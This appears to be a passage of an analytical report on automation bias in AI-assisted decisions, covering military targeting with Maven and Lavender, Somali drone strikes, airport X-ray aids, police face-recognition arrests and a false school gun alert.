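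In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Analysts hurried to update the records of thousands of possible targets, starting with mobile weapons and whatever most threatened American forces. Fixed sites came later, and the analysts had not finished when the bombing began. CNN's sources said much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*).

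Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. A civilian-harm team might have rechecked the site. Such reviews had become routine in recent years, though they weren't mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams, and the one at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one. Planners did not involve the remaining staff member. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

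Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials had used a satellite image about seven years old that did not show the school. This doesn't fit the history well, because an image from 2019 should have shown the fence and the playground. Perhaps the image was older than reported, or perhaps somebody looked at it and did not recognise a school. Newer images would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

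### The dead and the official response

Published death tolls for the strike differ:

| Origin of the figure | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as reported in July | 182 | 168 |
| Iran's Press TV, as reported in November | 168 | 123 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg, June | nearly 200 | about 120 |
| Bloomberg, September | more than 150 | at least 123 |

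The July and Amnesty figures come from SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, and the November figure comes from *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. One Iranian count gives 168 as the number of children killed, and the other gives it as the total killed. Somebody may have mistaken the total for the number of children, in which case the sources disagree much less than they seem to. Four of the five put the number of dead children between about 120 and 123.

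The American government first suggested that Iran was responsible, but weapons analysts identified fragments at the school as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said that preliminary findings "correlated" the strike with US forces, according to Zee News. President Trump said in June that nobody had deliberately targeted the school, and in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

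In September a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in two strikes on the same day, one at Minab and another in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission said the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights, and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

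Cooper had appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead the Pentagon's inquiry, and the general submitted his findings in April. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers had written to Hegseth about civilian casualties in Iran, and draft bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release, at least to lawmakers. In November, Iran said it had started legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

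Most public information about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials. Some of them took part in the inquiry and should know its evidence, but outsiders cannot check what they left out.

### Two accounts of the missing warning

Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. These staff expected it to flag outdated information and contradictions in the intelligence about a target, though it is unclear why. If they took the lack of a flag as a sign that the record was sound, they made an error of omission, as the Gettysburg's sailors did with their IFF.

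In July, CNN's sources had given a different account, saying the Pentagon's targeting systems did carry warnings that some records were years old and needed checking again. A flagged site needed a senior officer's approval to go onto the target list, they said, and senior commanders gave that approval for the sake of "expediency". Two of the sources said this decision directly contributed to the strike on the school.

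According to CNN, people overrode a correct computer warning, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. Both accounts can still be true. The old intelligence came from two databases, the Modernized Integrated Database and its planned successor, MARS. It is unclear whether warnings from these databases also appeared in Maven. If they did not, a senior officer could have dismissed a warning that more junior staff never saw, and the junior staff could have taken the lack of a warning in Maven as reassurance.

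Overestimating Maven and approving a target despite knowing that its record is old call for different remedies. Staff who overestimate Maven need to know what it doesn't check. That knowledge would not have stopped a commander who knew the record was old and approved the target anyway, but a rule against approving any flagged building without a recent image might have.

A hypothetical example shows why he might have been tempted. Suppose 400 of 1,000 proposed targets carry a warning about old data, and two of those 400 have become civilian sites, or one in every 200 flagged targets. Rechecking every flagged record at an hour each would take 20 analysts two ten-hour days. A commander who has approved dozens of flagged targets and seen that most old records are still correct will start to treat the warning as a formality.

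He could still have struck the other 600 targets first. Leaving 400 buildings for two days would have had a drawback, because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but the buildings would usually still have been there to strike. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, drew a related distinction to Bloomberg between emergencies and planned targets, especially in an operation that a government starts by choice.

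### What trust contributed at Minab

The officials described an accumulation of smaller failures. Few of these depended on anybody's trust in software:

| Reported failure | Connection to trust in software |
|---|---|
| The main database still listed the school as a Guard facility | None. The record was wrong years before Maven became central to US targeting |
| The 2019 remark stayed in a separate tool | None |
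| Commanders wanted a very large attack quickly | Indirect, if they believed that Maven made the pace safe |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Indirect, if planners believed that Maven made a review unnecessary |
| Senior commanders approved records despite warnings | None, or too little trust in the warnings |
| Staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence | Direct |

Even if the staff had not trusted Maven at all, they would have had a record listing the site as a Guard facility, and investigators found that the people involved were highly confident that it was one. Distrust of Maven might have led somebody to look for a newer photograph. But the staff had too many targets and too little time to do that for all of them, and nothing about this one seems to have stood out. Overtrust in Maven probably removed a chance to catch the error but did not cause it.

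This overtrust is unusual because the Centcom staff seem to have misunderstood what Maven's job was. Most experiments on automation bias test whether people overestimate how often a system is right. Lee and See would call the staff's error a mistake about the system's purpose. An accuracy figure would not correct it, because Maven could have combined its 150 inputs perfectly and still passed on an outdated record.

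Palantir told Bloomberg that neither the data nor the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. This is compatible with the officials' account, because staff can overtrust software that works as designed. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but that users often come to expect something different from what the contract specifies. Palantir has an interest in protecting its product, and officials may prefer an account in which software and junior staff share the blame with the commanders who set the deadline.

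### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel used AI to propose targets in Gaza before the United States used Maven against Iran. A system called the Gospel generated proposed targets using machine learning. Another, Lavender, identified people with apparent links to Hamas and at one stage listed 37,000 of them, as Airwars also reports.

The Israeli magazine +972 published the main account of Lavender in April 2024, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. Others said the check often consisted of confirming that the target was a man. According to the magazine, the army had examined a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90 per cent were correct, and then allowed wide use of Lavender's list.

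The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently before a strike.

If +972's figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. With a random sample of 300, the true error rate would be between roughly 7 and 13 per cent, or about 2,500 to 5,000 people. The army did not strike everyone on the list, so these figures are not death counts. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour days. But the 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of his own work, and others may have taken longer.

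The two sides disagree more about how the army used the software than about the software itself. An army can call a list a database for analysts while its soldiers treat every name on it as approved. The army's records of how many names analysts rejected could settle much of the disagreement. If one name in ten was wrong and analysts examined each one independently, they should have rejected about a tenth of the names. A rejection rate close to zero would support the officer who called himself a stamp.

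A Washington Post account published in December 2024 put more weight on the level of confidence that the Israeli military was willing to accept. This matters because when a system scores people, somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a person counts as a target. Suppose a high cut-off gives 10,000 names, of which 5 per cent are wrong, and a lower one gives 20,000, of which 10 per cent are wrong. The lower cut-off adds 10,000 names and 1,500 errors, so 15 per cent of the added names are wrong. An officer who hears that the longer list is 90 per cent accurate may not realise that the added names are only 85 per cent accurate.

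The reported practice of accepting a known error rate also complicates any claim that Israeli officers trusted Lavender too much. If an analyst believes that a tenth of the names are wrong, and approves them all because her commanders have accepted that rate, her trust is perfectly calibrated. Teaching her about the system's errors would not change what she approves. If the reports are accurate, the harm came at least partly from a decision about how many wrongly identified people it was acceptable to attack.

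### Somalia before and after Maven

Single strikes can't show whether AI-assisted targeting makes civilian harm more common overall. Airwars and The Intercept tried to find out by comparing US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017. The system in question was a set of early algorithms for analysing drone video, much less than the software that Centcom used in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the analysis on a website about AI, gives the counts:

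| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

(The last row follows from the first two.)

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but the number of strikes also more than doubled. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for about 19. The increase in total deaths shows how much more danger Somalis lived in, but the rate is a better guide to whether the Americans chose their targets less carefully.

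The rise in the rate may be chance. About nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians before Maven arrived, compared with about 31 of 153 (one in five) afterward. Even if the risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time. Among the strikes that harmed civilians, the average number of deaths was slightly lower after Maven's arrival.

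American policy also changed during the period being compared. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed an earlier rule requiring near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Since Maven arrived nine months later, the two years "before Maven" include nine months under the looser rules. A better comparison would use three periods: strict rules, loose rules without Maven, and loose rules with it. If the rate of harm jumped in March 2017 and then stayed level, the looser rules would be a more likely cause than Maven.

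Going by the military's own figures, the surge in strikes seems to have begun before Maven. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 in 2019 by the time Amnesty International published a critical report that March, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). In its reply to the same report, the Pentagon counted 110 strikes since June 2017, according to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*. Subtracting the strikes of 2018 and 2019 from 110 leaves 35, the full 2017 total, so nearly all of that year's strikes seem to have happened from June onwards, at about five a month. The pace was about four a month in 2018, Maven's first full year in Somalia.

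That fits the looser rules better than it fits Maven. But the pace more than doubled in early 2019, and Maven could have contributed, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster. Africa Command attributed the increase to its Somali partners, who it said had become more capable and were gathering more information about targets.

All the counts are uncertain. *Appendix A* (2023), a compilation of Airwars data for a longer period, lists 329 likely American strikes against al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda in Somalia, of which Africa Command had claimed 245. If news of an unclaimed strike gets out mainly when civilians die, the data will exaggerate the harm per strike. The counts may also miss civilian deaths. The Nation reported that Amnesty's researchers investigated only five strikes in one region and found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths, at a time when Africa Command said it had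 killed no civilians. Closer investigation may therefore raise the count even if the strikes stay the same.

It is also unclear how much operators used the software. The first Maven models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the first models on drone footage from there. Operators who found the software poor may have ignored it, or they may have followed it anyway because Somalia was, as the programme's integration lead told Manson, "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

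Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this conclusion, but they are equally weak evidence that Maven increased harm, and they contain no information about trust.

### Strikes without a record of how they began

A better study would compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes that did not, but the US military may be unable to tell which of its strikes used AI. On 2 February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Centcom's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify threats. One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent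 his family a letter of condolence.

When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, because it means the military can't rule out that AI was involved.

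A clear answer about AI's role would have settled only part of this case, because Al-Rawi was a bystander. The software might have identified the car correctly, and the mistake might have been to fire while someone was standing next to it. Investigators would need to know what the software had proposed, what the operator could see at launch, and whether anyone had looked for people nearby.

Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not examine the technology behind the choice of target. This would not be hard to change. Whitworth said his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If the label stayed attached to a target until the strike, an investigator could find it. Studying how much reviewers relied on AI would take more than the label, but it would be possible if the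 record also included the time each reviewer spent, any warning on the screen and the reason for overriding it.

The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the department's civilian-harm work in May 2026. By then Hegseth had cut its staff by about 90 per cent, although Centcom later refilled a few posts. An auditor can tell from staff lists and procedures whether anyone is left to investigate a strike. But even with more staff, investigators can't recover the software's role in a strike if nobody recorded it at the time.

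### Whether AI could prevent such mistakes

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA who has studied civilian harm in US operations, argues that AI can reduce misidentification. Human analysts make such mistakes without AI, as in August 2021, when an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians.

Minab makes Lewis's argument more plausible. The fence, the separate entrance and the football pitch had been visible from space for years. Software that compared each target's record with new satellite images could have flagged the site for review, and fatigue would not have made it less reliable after the first few hundred records. After the strike, Palantir added similar tools to Maven. They re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools had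 already found some anomalies.

Commanders could cancel out an improvement in accuracy by striking more often. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong place, and commanders use the time it saves to strike twice as many targets, just as many wrong places get hit. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran within a month. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that the military uses these systems primarily to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Software built for that purpose could still protect civilians, but only if people use some of the time it saves to check targets.

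Analysts may also check less once software checks for them. Suppose ten sites on a target list have become civilian, and analysts working by hand find five. A tool that finds eight would leave two undetected if the analysts stopped checking, or one if they continued and found half of the rest. Either result is better than having no tool. A tool that finds four would leave six undetected if the analysts stopped, which is worse than having no tool, but three if they continued.

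Centcom staff who expected Maven to catch outdated records may now be closer to the truth, but whether that makes civilians safer depends on how many such records the new tools miss. The phrase "some anomalies" doesn't specify that number. Palantir or the Pentagon could estimate it by running the tools on old target lists for which the true use of every site is now known, and counting the schools they fail to flag.

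## Airport screening, face recognition and weapon detection

Researchers can show working airport screeners a known number of bombs and count how many they miss, which is rarely possible with a targeting system. Police use of face recognition leaves court records, and a false gun alert at an American school in 2025 left a timeline accurate to the minute. People in these jobs misuse automated output in different ways. Screeners dismiss many correct alarms, while some detectives have arrested people on a face recognition match alone.

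### How an X-ray aid marks a bag

An airport X-ray machine colours objects by their density and estimated atomic number. Most explosives fall into the category with the lowest atomic numbers, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains. A complete bomb also has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and usually wires, which trained screeners learn to recognise. A bare block of explosive has none of these and often looks like a harmless lump of organic material.

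Detection software draws a red frame around anything that might be explosive. In most countries, a flagged bag goes automatically to a second search, where staff test it for traces of explosive or open it. Elsewhere, the screener at the X-ray machine looks at the frame and decides whether the bag needs searching. Most experiments with professional screeners test the arrangement in which the screener decides.

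Real bombs are extremely rare, so airports insert stored images of threats into the X-rays of real bags and also run covert tests. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, estimates that 1 to 2 per cent of X-ray images contain real or simulated explosives as a result. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that screeners also learn from the inserted images whether they were right, which they seldom find out in real work.

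### Correct alarms that screeners dismissed

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on simulated bags with one of three aids. An aid similar to those in use at the time marked 86 per cent of the explosives and 20 per cent of the harmless bags. Screeners using it ignored about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives, so they found fewer bare explosives than the aid would have found alone. Screeners did much better with complete bombs, finding 79 to 88 per cent of them even with an aid that marked only 21 per cent.

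Screeners accepted alarms about as often as the alarms were correct. When 30 per cent of an aid's alarms were correct, screeners accepted 28 or 32 per cent of them, and when half were correct, screeners accepted 48 per cent. Matching the rate is a poor strategy if a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary search. Screeners accepted correct alarms more often than false ones, so they weren't choosing at random.

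They might accept even fewer alarms at a real checkpoint. If 1 to 2 per cent of bags contain real or simulated explosives, only about 4 to 8 per cent of the same aid's alarms would be correct, because false alarms on the many harmless bags would far outnumber correct ones. The same base-rate effect applied to the ship's identification aid.

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, then made the bombs harder to see by hiding them in laptops and other electronics. They tested 100 screeners and analysed 98. One group saw the electronics on separate trays without an aid. The other two groups had an aid, and one saw the electronics on separate trays while the other saw them inside packed bags. The aid marked 75 per cent of the bombs and 9 per cent of the images without bombs. Screeners knew these rates, practised with feedback,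 and had up to 15 seconds per image.

| | Trays, with aid | Bags, with aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms accepted | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms accepted | 13% | 8% |
| Bombs missed when the aid had not marked them | 60% | 82% |
| All bombs found | about 54% | about 39% |

(The last row follows from the others.)

The aid helped people find bombs in the trays, since the group without it found significantly fewer. No group searched packed bags without the aid, so the experiment can't show whether it helped there. The aid marked 75 per cent of the bombs, but both groups that used it found far fewer than that.

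If staff had searched everything the aid marked, plus whatever the screeners picked out themselves, they would have stopped about 85 per cent of the bombs on trays and 80 per cent of those in bags. These estimates are based on the paper's figures and assume the searches missed nothing. Staff would also have searched about 18 per cent of harmless trays instead of 9, and 13 per cent of harmless bags instead of 4. Earlier simulations cited by CASRA suggest an airport can search 5 per cent of bags without extra staff, but CASRA calls searching 20 per cent impractical.

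### Threats that the aid missed

Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners missed most of the bombs the aid failed to mark because they relied too much on the absence of a mark. This is only partly convincing. The group without an aid missed more than 46 per cent of the bombs on trays, so the aided group would probably have missed many of the unmarked ones anyway. Each screener also saw only four unmarked bombs among 338 unmarked images, so it was reasonable to expect an unmarked image to be safe.

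Screeners found a much larger share of the bombs their aid missed when they could recognise the bombs themselves. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) tested 112 screeners and analysed results from 99. It used ordinary bombs in bags and an aid that again marked 75 per cent of them. The screeners found 90 to 93 per cent of all the bombs. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60 per cent of the bombs the aid missed, compared with 18 to 40 per cent in the experiment with electronics.

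However, the same aid made some other weapons harder to find. It sometimes drew a frame around a harmless object in a bag that had a knife elsewhere. Screeners whose false alarms included such frames had a knife detection rate about 8 percentage points lower than those whose false alarms all fell on harmless bags. The frame may have drawn their attention away from the knife, or they may have stopped searching after checking the framed object.

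Experience also changed how people used an aid. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared how 30 certified screeners and 31 students searched for guns and knives. Half of each group had an aid that was 75 per cent reliable. The aid improved the students' detection but not the screeners'. Screeners still followed it more often than students did, and both groups reported similar trust in it. The aid never missed a threat, so the study did not test how experienced screeners respond when an aid fails to flag one.

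In the 2022 experiment, trust scores from the 59 screeners who completed a questionnaire did not significantly predict whether they accepted alarms or relied on the absence of one. The sample may have been too small to detect a modest relationship, but the result matches the finding for the Army aviators.

### A face search returns candidates

Police usually start a face-recognition search with a still from a surveillance video. The software compares the face with a database, often of mug shots, and returns the people it scores as most similar. An officer then picks one of them or none. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil-liberties group, points out that most or all of those people are not the person in the picture. That person may not be in the database.

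A larger database contains more lookalikes. If one stranger in 50,000 resembled the culprit closely enough to fool both the software and a detective, a search of 250,000 mug shots would return about five such people, whether or not it returned the culprit.

Comparing the photographs by eye is a weak check, because the software has already selected people who look alike. Showing a candidate's photo to a witness has the same weakness. The psychologist Gary Wells told the Washington Post that a witness may pick the candidate because the software found someone so similar. Useful checks use evidence other than the face, such as bank records, fingerprints or where the person was that day.

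Face recognition software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs. According to Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University, nobody has independently tested its accuracy as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list of possible matches.

### Arrests without corroboration

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 75 American police departments that used face recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it led to arrests, and 23 of those kept enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23 arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

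Fifteen of the 23 departments had made arrests without corroboration, but that count doesn't show what share of arrests lacked it. An uncorroborated arrest can also catch the right person. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests, and one of the people arrested pleaded guilty to theft.

The Post also counted eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a face-recognition result. In 2021 detectives near St. Louis showed a photo of Christopher Gatlin to a security guard who had suffered a brain injury in the attack they were investigating. The guard first picked another man, but a detective coached him until he picked Gatlin, who spent 16 months in jail. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

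A bank sent police a video clip of the wrong customer, Jason Vernau, and face recognition software correctly identified him. More accurate software would not have helped, but checking the time of the transaction would have cleared him.

Court cases in 2026 have added detail about more recent arrests:

| Person | Arrest | Check that police reportedly skipped or overrode |
|---|---|---|
| Angela Lipps | July 2025 | Travel and bank records placing her in Tennessee during thefts in North Dakota; a neck tattoo that the suspect lacked |
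| Robert Dillon | August 2024 | Whether he was a regular at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home, as the suspect reportedly was |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | 2024 | Whether he was at the bank when someone presented a fraudulent cheque |
| Jason Killinger | September 2023 | Photo identification in his pocket, under a different name from the suspect's |

Much of this comes from the plaintiffs' own complaints, which courts have not yet tested. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* summarises Dillon's complaint. His case is notable because police had about eight months to check the software's possible match before they arrested him.

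The Lipps case comes closest to a controlled comparison because two neighbouring police departments saw the same match. West Fargo declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, while Fargo obtained a warrant, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Lipps spent more than five months in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges. Fargo officials later acknowledged errors in the investigation. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that West Fargo's policy forbade officers from relying only on a face-recognition result. That may explain the difference, but Osorio says Florence had a similar rule, and it didn't protect him.

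Killinger's arrest is the clearest example of automation bias, because the officer had evidence that the match was wrong. A casino's system had matched Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. When Killinger's driving licence showed another name, the officer suspected him of having an accomplice at the motor-vehicle department. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that a supervisor told the officer to make the arrest and confirm Killinger's identity from his fingerprints. In January 2026 the officer testified that the arrest should never have happened. He also said that the department customarily accepted such matches, so he may have been relying on his colleagues' practice as much as on the software.

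In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against a Florence detective. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He did not decide whether the detective had done so.

### Why nobody knows the error rate

By September 2026 Clare Garvie of the Policing Project knew of at least 16 wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States, twice the Post's count from January 2025. Killinger, Dillon and Osorio were all arrested before the Post published its count, but their cases came to light later, so the increase doesn't show that such arrests are becoming more common.

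The known cases also overrepresent people who could prove their innocence and find a lawyer. Someone who had no alibi, or who pleaded guilty to get out of jail, would probably not be counted. Many defendants don't know that police used the software. The Washington Post obtained records from 15 states of more than 1,000 investigations that used it, and found that police rarely told the people they arrested (*Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests*, 2024).

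Dividing the 16 known wrongful arrests by the 1,000 investigations would not give a meaningful error rate, because the two figures come from different sets of departments and years. Researchers would need the number of searches, the number of arrests that followed, and an independent check of who was guilty. Police departments rarely publish even the number of searches.

### The Kenwood alert

On 20 October 2025, police handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after software mistook his bag of crisps for a gun. The software, made by Omnilert, analyses video from more than 7,000 cameras in the county's schools and sends suspicious images to the school district's safety staff. They either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Other staff receive the alerts and cancellations for information only.

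A joint statement from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the county police and a local councilman gives most of this timeline:

| Time | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert's software | Sent an alert for review |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | The district's head of school safety, its school safety manager, and a safe-schools facilitator from the county police | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
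| 7.17 pm | The school's principal | Reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school |
| Soon after | The resource officer | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
| About 7.23 pm | County police | Arrived, pointed guns at Allen, then handcuffed and searched him |

The arrival time comes only from Particle News, a news aggregator, so it is less certain than the rest.

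The people who checked the software's alerts rejected the false alarm within two minutes. One of them worked with the police department whose officers later drew their guns. The principal acted on the alert eleven minutes after it was cancelled. A district spokesperson said she had not immediately realised this, according to ABC 17 News.

The principal was mistaken about the status of the alert, much as the Gettysburg's watch officers were mistaken about the status of their IFF. This is hard to call overtrust in the software, because a principal who believes an alert is still open has good reason to tell an officer, even if she thinks it is probably false.

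The alert also became more alarming as people passed it on. The software had flagged a possible gun for somebody to check, but the police later said they were responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". An officer who hears that from a colleague has little reason to suspect that it began as an unconfirmed software alert, or that trained staff had already rejected it.

Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* reports that Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. Allen, who said police had shown him the image, told The Baltimore Banner that it looked nothing like a gun. The district's superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology. That fairly describes software that sends doubtful images to people for review, but the district also had unreviewed alerts sent to people who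 could call the police.

### Screeners, detectives and school staff compared

| | Airport X-ray | Face recognition | School gun detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often an alert or candidate is right | About 4–8% of alarms for the 2020 aid, including tests | Unknown | Unknown, but probably low because guns in schools are rare |
| Time to check | 15 seconds at many airports | Often days or months | One or two minutes at Kenwood |
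| Who suffers from a false alarm | A passenger, who is delayed | The person arrested | The student whom police confront |
| Who suffers from a miss | Everyone on the aircraft | Victims of an unsolved crime | Everyone in the school |
| Feedback to the operator | Prompt for inserted threats | Late, if it comes at all | Prompt after a police search, but not for a gun that the software missed |

How well people check doesn't depend only on how much time they have. Kenwood's reviewers needed two minutes or less, while some detectives who had months didn't make a phone call that could have cleared the suspect.

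Feedback explains more of the difference in trust between airport screeners and detectives who use face recognition. Screeners see false alarms on every shift and learn to doubt the alarms. A detective may make an arrest and never hear that the case collapsed, so his experience gives him little reason to doubt the software. This fits the target-identification experiments, where people tended to ignore an aid if they had watched it fail and to follow it if they hadn't.

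Airport staff may also dismiss alarms to avoid searching bags, and detectives may accept face recognition matches to avoid an investigation, regardless of how much they trust the system. Saving effort can't fully explain the results of the X-ray experiments, because nobody had to search a bag after a simulated alarm, though screeners may have brought habits from work. Researchers could separate the two explanations by requiring half the screeners in an experiment to write a reason whenever they dismiss an alarm. If those screeners accepted many more alarms than the others but reported the same trust in the aid, effort would be the better explanation.

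## Training, design and rules meant to correct misplaced trust

A remedy for misplaced trust should reduce errors, but researchers often ask only whether people trust or like it. Konaev and colleagues found in 2021 that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied operators' trust directly. Most were meant to "build trust into the system" through features such as transparency. Much of the evidence on what reduces errors therefore comes from civilian tasks.

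*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. About a third of the experiments were on health care, and most of the 35 measured automation bias by how often people agreed with wrong recommendations. The review is therefore more useful as evidence about these errors of commission than about undertrust or what happens when a system gives no warning.

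### Training people to expect failures

Seeing a system fail during training teaches operators that it can fail and, if the training is good, when to expect failure. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, described by Romeo and Conti, 116 people saw either an AI system's strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors than those who saw the weaknesses first, but the second group underestimated the system. Explaining the system's outputs made people more confident in themselves but didn't remove the effect of the first impression.

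Warning people that a system can make mistakes may also help. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people to select job candidates with an AI dashboard. Those who received this warning checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly, and thorough checkers made better decisions. Stressing that participants were responsible for the decision had no significant effect on checking. If this holds for soldiers, reminding them after an accident that they are accountable won't make them check much more. Vague warnings may not help much either. In another experiment, giving 92 radiologists positive or negative information about AI made no significant difference to their diagnoses.

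Knowing the subject seems to help more reliably. Among 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with false AI advice, although the training was not randomly assigned. In a study of loan decisions, 40 students relied less on wrong predictions when they had information about lending. An air-defence course might therefore help more by teaching how airliners climb out of a nearby airport than by teaching how a neural network works.

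The main argument for practising without the aid is Bainbridge's, that operators lose skills they don't use. The closest evidence compares people with different amounts of experience. When an AI gave 27 radiologists wrong suggestions about mammograms, the accuracy of the least experienced fell from 80 to 20 per cent, and that of the most experienced from 82 to 46 per cent. Experience reduced the effect, but it was still large. Experience also mainly reduced errors of commission, while errors of omission were similar in all groups. Manual practice might therefore do little to help a crew that doesn't know its IFF is down.

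At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, called for more AI education across the armed forces, Military Times reported. The West Point results give his proposal little support, because they can't separate the effects of education and selection, and because knowing more about AI did not predict who resisted bad advice.

A short course on AI might worsen misplaced trust if a little background in AI was what made people in Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey more willing to change their answers. An academy could check this by teaching AI to half its new cadets in the first term and the rest in the second, and testing everyone between the two terms.

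### Explanations and confidence displays

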